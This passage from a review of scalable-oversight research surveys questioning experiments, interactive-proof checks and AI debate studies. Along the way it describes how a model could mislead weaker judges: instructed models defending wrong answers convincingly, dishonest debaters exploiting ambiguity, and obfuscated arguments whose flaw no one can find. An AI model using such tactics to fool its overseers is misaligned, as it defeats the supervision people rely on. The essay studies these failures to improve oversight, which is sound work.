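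People presumably ask more when a question is hard, so this doesn't mean asking did harm. But it fits a simple strategy in which participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

Rough arithmetic shows how well people could do by copying the assistant only when they don't know the answer. Suppose someone knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses the other 57, getting a quarter of those right. The total is 57, which is what participants scored alone. If the person instead copies the assistant on those 57 questions, and it gets 57% of them right, the total is 76. The assisted participants scored 75. The assistant would probably do worse than its average on questions that people find hard, so copying alone might not get quite that far. Still, participants could have scored 75 with little or no skill at catching the assistant's errors. The benefit would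 also shrink as models improve, because people would know fewer things that the model doesn't.

The gain on QuALITY, the reading task, is better evidence for questioning. Participants could not already know the answer to a question about a story they had never read, and accuracy was unrelated to the length of the conversation. But they could check the assistant's claims against the text, so the result supports questioning only where the supervisor has a source to check.

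### Participants who knew almost nothing

The first of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* used topics that participants were expected to know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and they were not allowed to search the web. The instructions described the assistant as usually but not always right, and included the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful. Each person got three questions that the assistant had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand, and one that it had got wrong.

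Participants scored 55% before talking to the assistant and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the assistant's original answers. When the original answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (38%) still got the question right. The overall score implies that participants got about 82% right when the assistant was right.

Even the 38% overstates how well questioning worked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the assistant switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants had learned nothing useful, apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, already known the answer, or broken the rules by looking elsewhere. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the assistant's errors, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together by probing.

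Half the participants first read the assistant's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference in the planned analysis. In an exploratory analysis, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the assistant was wrong. This is some reason to think an opposing argument helps. Rahman (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, likewise reports an advantage of 4–10% for debate over consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

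These results probably differ from Bowman's mainly because the participants knew less. Bowman's participants scored 57% alone on exam questions where guessing gives 25%, while those in the later experiment scored 55% where guessing gives 50%. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the later participants knew about 10 answers in 100, compared with 43 for Bowman's, so they had much less to add to what the assistant knew. They also had no text to check, unlike the people who worked on QuALITY, and only four questions in which to learn how to work with the assistant.

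### Does research help?

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

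Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Accepting every answer would again have scored 75%, so participants must have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. The list also did not help them catch wrong answers, possibly because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would guide a non-expert usefully.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people, this could easily be chance. Or the model's answers may have pulled everyone in the main experiment towards its own level of accuracy, including those who would have done better alone.

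After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help somewhat. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That seems likely, but a more direct test would have included a group that researched the same answers while believing they came from an unreliable source. In the peer-reviewed version, published in March 2026, the researchers caution that these null results provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly, since both interventions were very simple.

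### Why a usually correct model's errors are harder to catch

Most of what a good model says in support of a wrong answer may still be true. One question in the second experiment asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's answer went through the whole sentence, including the words for the funeral, which both options shared. Someone who looks up those words and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly will trust it more without having learned anything about which option is right.

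A good track record also makes it reasonable to ignore warning signs. Suppose that contradictions between a model's replies are four times as common when its answer is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right 75% of the time, the odds start at 3 to 1 in its favour, and a contradiction changes them to 4 to 3 against. If it is right 90% of the time, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a contradiction still leaves them at 9 to 4 in its favour. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the answer in the first case and accept it in the second.

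The better model makes fewer errors, but a person who reasons this way misses more of them. Reasoning this way may be acceptable for trivia, but it is a poor policy for a supervisor who must find rare, serious errors or detect a model that is honest except when it has something to gain.

Research on people working with AI in other settings suggests the same. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. When the AI was better than the person, the two working together typically did worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, they did better together than either did alone.

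Hiding the model's answer may not solve this, because a supervisor can often guess it. For example, a supervisor judging whether a capable model is honest about its aims knows what the model will claim, and may already be inclined to believe it.

### What would justify accepting an answer?

People need a reason to accept a model's claim other than its reputation or a convincing explanation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when questioning a single model can provide such a reason. They adapt interactive proofs, a method from theoretical computer science in which a verifier with limited resources questions an all-powerful prover that may be lying, and counts only its own checks as evidence.

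In the main example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel do not overlap. The organiser then picks items at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the list has 100 items and at least one is false, each random check has at least a 1% chance of picking a false one, whatever the model says.

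Zhang and colleagues' guarantees depend on several conditions.

- The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed. If the model changes its answer, the review starts again.
- Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.
- The person must carry out each check correctly with some known minimum probability, even if the model presents its replies in a confusing way.
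- Enough checks must fit within the person's time and attention.
- For a true claim to pass reliably, the model must also give adequate replies.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most

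1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. If all checks have the same q and c, the chance that a false claim survives n of them is at most the bound for one check raised to the power n. The person keeps checking until this chance is guaranteed to be below a chosen limit, such as 5%, and rejects the claim if time runs out first. A true claim must also survive every check. If the model replies adequately with probability at least a each time, a true claim's chance of acceptance is at least (a × c)ⁿ. This lower bound falls as n grows, so adding checks to guard against false claims also raises the risk of rejecting true ones.

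The conference example is a hard case. With 100 requirements and an organiser who does 90% of checks correctly, q is 0.99 and the bound for one check is 0.991. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 332 random checks, so going through the whole list twice would be quicker. A conflict-free schedule would also have almost no guaranteed chance of passing all 332 checks.

Stronger checks make the method more practical. A quick random test of the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) catches a wrong result at least half the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human error, five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort gives a rate of 6.2%, because a slip is more likely in one long calculation. But if the long calculation is half as demanding as they assume, its rate is also below 5%.

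The questions on surgery and law had no complete list of requirements to sample from. A participant could spot a contradiction but could not know how often a wrong answer would produce one. Finding a quotation in a QuALITY story is closer to a proper check, though a genuine quotation can still support a wrong interpretation.

No experiment has yet tested the method with a human verifier. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second model acts as the verifier, but it can ask any question and does not follow their rule for adding up evidence. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, and the rest were right 51.1% of the time. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25%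 of its right ones. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same questions, it accepted 37% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and 73% of the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong initial answers, or 15%. The sample is small, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in consultancy. Haiku probably accepted more of the real mistakes because a model's own mistakes fall on harder questions. Tests with assigned lies may therefore underestimate how often real mistakes get through.

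## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

Debate rewards a second model for pointing out the first model's errors, which a person questioning a single model would have to find alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models whose work people cannot judge directly. In the early tests, the debaters had a picture or a story that the judge could not see.

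### The rules

In the original proposal, two copies of a model get the same question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither copy benefits from covering for the other. The model learns by playing against itself, with the judge's decision as the reward. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

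Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, without covering all the merits of Alaska and Bali. Each debater attacks where it thinks the other is weakest, and the hope is that this single line of argument reaches the same result as a full discussion would. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded and should lose.

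The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. Two honest debaters would then be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Training would still have to find that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. One of their worries is belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

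Most experiments make one debater defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one, although the original game doesn't require anyone to lie. They do this to test directly whether an honest debater can beat a liar. If an honest debater can beat any liar, a model trained to win should become honest.

### How a short debate could settle a long question

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program limited to a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems it can solve alone form the class P. If it only has to check a solution it is given, it can handle the larger class NP. Sudoku is a familiar example, since a huge grid is hard to fill in but easy to check once completed.

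Debate adds replies, and replies to those replies. With H as the judge and q as the question, the first debater can force a win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement x₁ such that for every reply x₂ there is an answer x₃, and so on, after which the judge decides in the first debater's favour. If the number of turns can also grow modestly with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

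For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,498 primes below one million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up. If her total is false, at least one of the two figures is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice was telling the truth, Bob has no false figure to point to. For primes of up to 300 digits, the debate would take only about 1,000 rounds, although nobody could go through the numbers one by one.

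The judge has very little to do here, but the debaters need to know the right count for every range they discuss. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify this as a limitation of the 2018 theory, which assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. That soon becomes impossible as questions get longer. They designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a modest number of steps even if its opponent uses exponentially many. Neither result shows that people weigh arguments in ordinary language as reliably as a program adds two numbers, and Irving and colleagues call their 2018 result only an analogy.

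### A judge who sees a few pixels

Language models in 2018 could not debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They first trained a neural network, the judge, to identify a digit from four or six pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke. Then two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One had to claim the correct digit and the other a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the player claiming the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

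A search program played both sides and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge's own network to evaluate them. Both sides therefore played nearly as well as possible against this judge. The honest side scored on a picture only if it beat each of the nine possible lies in a separate game.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
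|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the benefit depends on making the liar commit to a digit. If the liar has claimed that a 5 is an 8, the honest player can reveal pixels that distinguish those two digits. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest player has to rule out all nine. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues blame this on a rule that let players reveal only pixels from the stroke, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

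The experiment shows that competition can select informative evidence for a judge with a very limited view. However, it involves no arguments, and the judge can rely completely on what it sees. Irving and colleagues considered that last condition essential, since debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

### Two null results with written arguments

Researchers moved from pictures to text using QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people write the questions after reading each story in full. People under tight time limits could answer only about half of them, so searching and skimming are often not enough.

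The debate experiments on this set date from 2022 to 2024. Their models are now outdated, since the strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, but the design problems that came up in the experiments remain.

The first two studies did not involve models. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the arguments, the quotations and the story itself. They could click on a quotation to see it in context, which confirmed that it was genuine.

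Three workers judged each question in each of three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the quotations but no arguments. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format explained this result, because the two writers had worked independently without answering each other.

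Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, for which they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with quotations. They tried out 32 judges and kept the better half. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment, could still consult the story, and could abstain. With the quotations alone, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, the judges abstained more often, and the arguments again made no significant difference.

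### Skilled human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were word for word from the story. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from New York University's debating team. The study used only questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone who read it at leisure had got right.

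Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds requested. This rewards honest probabilities and makes it slightly costly to go on. The comparison condition was assigned consultancy, with twice the space per turn for the consultant.

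Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The judges' average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who tossed a coin at the start and stopped would score −1, so by this measure the consultancies were worse than guessing, partly because they took longer and partly because confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

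The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully controlled. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the participants changed in the meantime. Partial controls supported the result.

Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges got 78% of its 87 debates right and 80% of its 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeated itself. Judges also chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended a wrong one, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. Debate had little room to help because judges could usually catch the dishonest consultant without it.

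### Models selected for persuasiveness

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from debates between models. Their judges could not see the story either. A tool checked each quotation against the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judges were told to trust only those. Debates ran for three rounds, and both debate and consultancy transcripts were limited to 900 words each.

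The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo with no further training. Before each turn, a debater drafted 16 arguments, and another copy of the model, which like the judge could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade. The team measured how persuasive each version was by having 20 debaters compete and giving them Elo ratings, as in chess. The version in the main experiment rated 141 points above the reference debater, which corresponds to beating it about 69% of the time.

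In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw no transcript were right 60% of the time. With a model as judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. On a set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the best model judge's accuracy without the story and with it. The human judgments cover only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy in every pilot experiment that compared them, and each pilot used different questions.

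Khan and colleagues also found that model judges reached the truth more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did. A debater with the correct answer won more often than the same debater with the wrong one, and this advantage grew with the debater's rating. In consultancy, picking the most persuasive draft helped wrong answers more than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained by RLHF already defend correct answers well, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

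This was the most encouraging result for Irving's central claim, since nobody had to know the right answers to make the debaters more persuasive. It is still weak evidence about models that are good at deceiving. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, though the team reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong option. Kenton and colleagues later found across more tasks that stronger debaters improved judge accuracy, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

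### Why did the results change?

| | What the judge saw of the story | Judgments | Debate compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | Three per question in each condition | The same quotations without arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to five minutes | 16 judges | The same quotations without arguments | 72.2% against 74.8% |
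| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | 250 | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Verified quotations | 163 | Consultancy | 78% against 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations | 953 | Consultancy | 88% against 78% |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why they found a benefit from debate and Parrish's group did not. Their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater always had the chance to rebut a lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't see the story, so they had to rely on the debate, while Parrish's judges may have learned more by skimming it.

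Later evidence counts against the first two. Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse with more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study of debaters trained on QuALITY, reports equal accuracy after one and two turns, and Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of turns had little effect. People may still need more rounds than models. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael's human debates came from judges who had stopped after the first round, before either side could reply.

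The debaters' skill matters more. Khan and colleagues' human judges did worse when GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1 debated, and Michael's comparison of students with GPT-4 also suggests this. But selecting persuasive arguments cannot explain why Khan's team succeeded with models where Michael's had failed. Khan's first pilot used the same model as Michael's team, GPT-4-32k, without any selection, and judges who read the finished debates were right at least 86% of the time. Different instructions to the model or easier questions may explain the remaining difference.

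Hiding the story from the judge is the most plausible of Michael's three explanations, but the question being tested also changed. Parrish's group tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the best quotations from both sides. The later studies tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who lies half the time. Debate could easily be better than that single adviser without helping a judge who already has the quotations, and Khan and colleagues' own data suggest that this is the case.

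### Is the gain only retrieval?

In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues let the debaters use verified quotations only, arguments only, or both. The model judge did best with quotations only and worst with arguments only, in both debate and consultancy. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer. Parrish's group had similarly found that people did better with quotations but gained nothing from the arguments around them. Of Khan's human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations.

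The main objection to the hidden-passage experiments is that the debaters may only be giving the judge back the parts of the story that the experimenters took away. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and conclude that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. The questions make retrieval easy. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs.

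The amount of text the judge sees cannot fully explain why debate helps, however. Michael's human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the debaters only 3.5%, or roughly 1,600 characters against 970, yet judges did better after the debates. Which passages they see also matters. A dishonest consultant quotes whatever seems to support the wrong answer and leaves out the rest, and the judge cannot tell whether contrary evidence doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong verdicts from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to produce that evidence. The most common fault in debates, found in 67% of wrong verdicts, was that the honest debater chose poor quotations.

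An opponent may also make a debater's claims more believable without quoting anything. Irving and colleagues tried an informal game in which two people argued about whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. If Alice misstates a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge has some reason to believe her when he doesn't. Michael and colleagues hypothesize that a similar effect explains why their debaters needed less quotation than their consultants did. But Khan's result with quotations alone suggests that model judges, at least, got little from this effect.

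A cleaner test would give the judge the same amount of text, picked by a neutral search for relevant paragraphs. If the judge then did as well as after a debate, the debate would have contributed nothing beyond retrieval. Even so, a supervisor of a very capable model might have no neutral searcher, since the searcher would be another model that could leave things out. Debate gives each debater an incentive to find what the other omitted.

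That incentive helps only under narrow conditions. Debaters must be able to quote the evidence, and the judge must be able to trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues expect that without verification a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and they point out that much of what a model has learned in training has no source to cite. The judge must also understand the quoted evidence, which is easy with QuALITY's stories. Even with these stories, Khan's model judge was less accurate after a debate (76%) than with the full text (92.5%).

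## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but understands less?

In the hidden-passage experiments, a judge could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. A layperson judging a debate between two physicists has a harder problem, because learning the physics would take years and might still not be enough. This judge can see the question and every argument, but still has to decide which expert to believe.

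### Physics puzzles and lay judges

A team at OpenAI began studying this question with people in 2019. Barnes and Christiano reported the team's main negative result in *Debate update* in 2020.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers, one correct and one clearly worse, and a judge who did not know the physics had to choose between them.

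Barnes and Christiano's team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. A few points' improvement over a baseline would not have been enough, because debate is supposed to give honesty a systematic advantage. The team also needed judges who were careful but knew little physics. Workers from an online platform often judged inattentively, so the team introduced a screening test that required them to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

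Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with a new one, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also break the problem up misleadingly and fill in the parts with true statements.

The team therefore structured the debates. Each debater supports an answer with several smaller claims and can object to the opponent's claims. The debate then moves to one disputed claim, which the debaters break up in the same way, and the process repeats. The judge decides only who is right about the last, narrowest disagreement.

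### Cross-examination

This structure made it harder to dodge questions, but it made ambiguity more useful to a liar. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. Both are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then they count 5 twice. The liar can answer an objection to the addition by saying that the second range starts just above 5, and an objection to the second count by saying that the range starts at 5.

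One clarifying question would settle this for primes, but the physics debates were harder to clear up. "The displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it. It might also refer to the volume below the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. The character limit left debaters too little room to explain these distinctions to a judge who was new to the concepts.

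The team addresses this problem with cross-examination. The experimenters save a copy of a debater each time it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot pick the more convenient meaning. If its answer is that the second range runs from just above 5 to 10, the honest debater attacks the second claim, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If its answers are inconsistent, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge.

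Human debaters can't be copied the way models can, so the team devised substitutes for a copy, such as a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement and has to answer questions about it.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for a judge to read. This result, like the 2018 one, assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

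### A false argument whose error nobody can find

Cross-examination can establish what a claim means, but the honest debater still has to know which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Both debaters therefore know that RSA-2048 is not prime, and the dishonest one claims that it is.

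The smaller of the two primes has at most 309 digits. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible values in two, choosing the point so that neither debater can tell which part is more likely to contain the prime. The dishonest debater then claims that the lower part contains no factor and that the upper part contains none. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. The dishonest debater splits the chosen part in the same way, and the honest debater guesses again.

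Each guess halves the chance that the range under debate still contains the error. After ten splits the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and after 20 it is about 1 in a million. It would take roughly 1,000 splits to reach a single number that the judge could check, and that number would almost certainly not be a factor, so the judge would side with the liar. When Alice and Bob debated how many primes lie below one million, Bob could always find Alice's error because he knew the right count for every range. In the debate about factors, both debaters know that the overall claim is false, but neither knows which part of it is false.

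The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain an error, because the honest debater also relies on one, a proof that the test for primes is reliable. The dishonest debater can say that some step of this proof must be wrong, and that it is hard to tell which. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments.

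Barnes and Christiano concede that an honest debater could probably handle this example by explaining that finding factors is much harder than following a proof, so failing to find the error in the liar's argument means little. But they say they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these did look like honest arguments.

The strategy is quite general. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim and that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions by the same method.

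Formal logic shows why this hides the error. A debater defending a false statement F can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false. If A is false, "A implies F" counts as true because its condition fails. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Splitting each of them again with a new uncertain statement gives four assertions, one of which is false, and 20 rounds give about a million.

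The problem also came up unplanned in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. One researcher, playing both sides, used Bernoulli's principle to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. The researcher was fairly sure this was wrong, because of a separate argument about perpetual motion, but could not find the mistake.

A reader of the report suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having worked through many physics problems and sensing that one approach will get messy, which a layperson cannot check. Experts are justified in believing many things that they could not prove to a layperson one step at a time, and a very capable model may be in the same position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*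 (2024) points out that a model may also reach its answer by a short computation when a version that people could judge would be too long for the model to write out. Debate is supposed to avoid this by exploring only a small part of the long version, but the natural ways of doing so are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

If Barnes and Christiano are right, debate can establish a conclusion only when the argument for it is either short enough to search for errors more or less at random or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument.

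But their evidence is qualitative. They give no figures for how often judges were fooled, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaw in the arguments. Perhaps someone with a better understanding of physics would have found it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of pointing to an error. The prover can then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only about 37%, and a prover who does not know where the flaw is cannot tell which estimate to dispute. An honest debater can then win with about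 as much computation as its opponent uses. This guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not change the conclusion much. A true conclusion that needs all 1,000 steps would violate this assumption, so the protocol might fail to establish some truths. The guarantee also requires people to judge the smallest claims reliably enough.

### Model judges with nothing hidden

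The experiments with models tested whether a weaker judge does better after hearing stronger models argue about a question that everyone can see. They used short exchanges, so they reveal little about obfuscated arguments.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, logic, science and other subjects, as well as the hidden-article questions. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it helped judges little compared with answering alone. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5's improvement was barely significant (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0's was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate than alone.

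Kenton and colleagues also looked at open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. Judges caught wrong choices much more often than in open consultancy, but accepted correct ones slightly less often. Because the models usually chose correctly, overall accuracy was at best about the same as in open consultancy. They suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions directly but not to judge debates.

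### When does a critic help?

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues found clearer benefits from debate with newer models and a different format. A model acts as the proposer and solves a problem, then the same model acts as the critic and either endorses the answer or disputes it. The two exchange arguments, and a weaker judge rules the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same proposer without a critic.

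The problems were 976 competitive-programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw each problem and answer in full. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to find out how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking: without critic / with critic |
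|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy worked better and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the safer estimate.

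In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. On a puzzle, for example, a critic might point out a grid that the proposer's rule did not fit, and the judge could then check it. On the programming tasks, two independent consultants with no critic did not produce the same gain, so the benefit there did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

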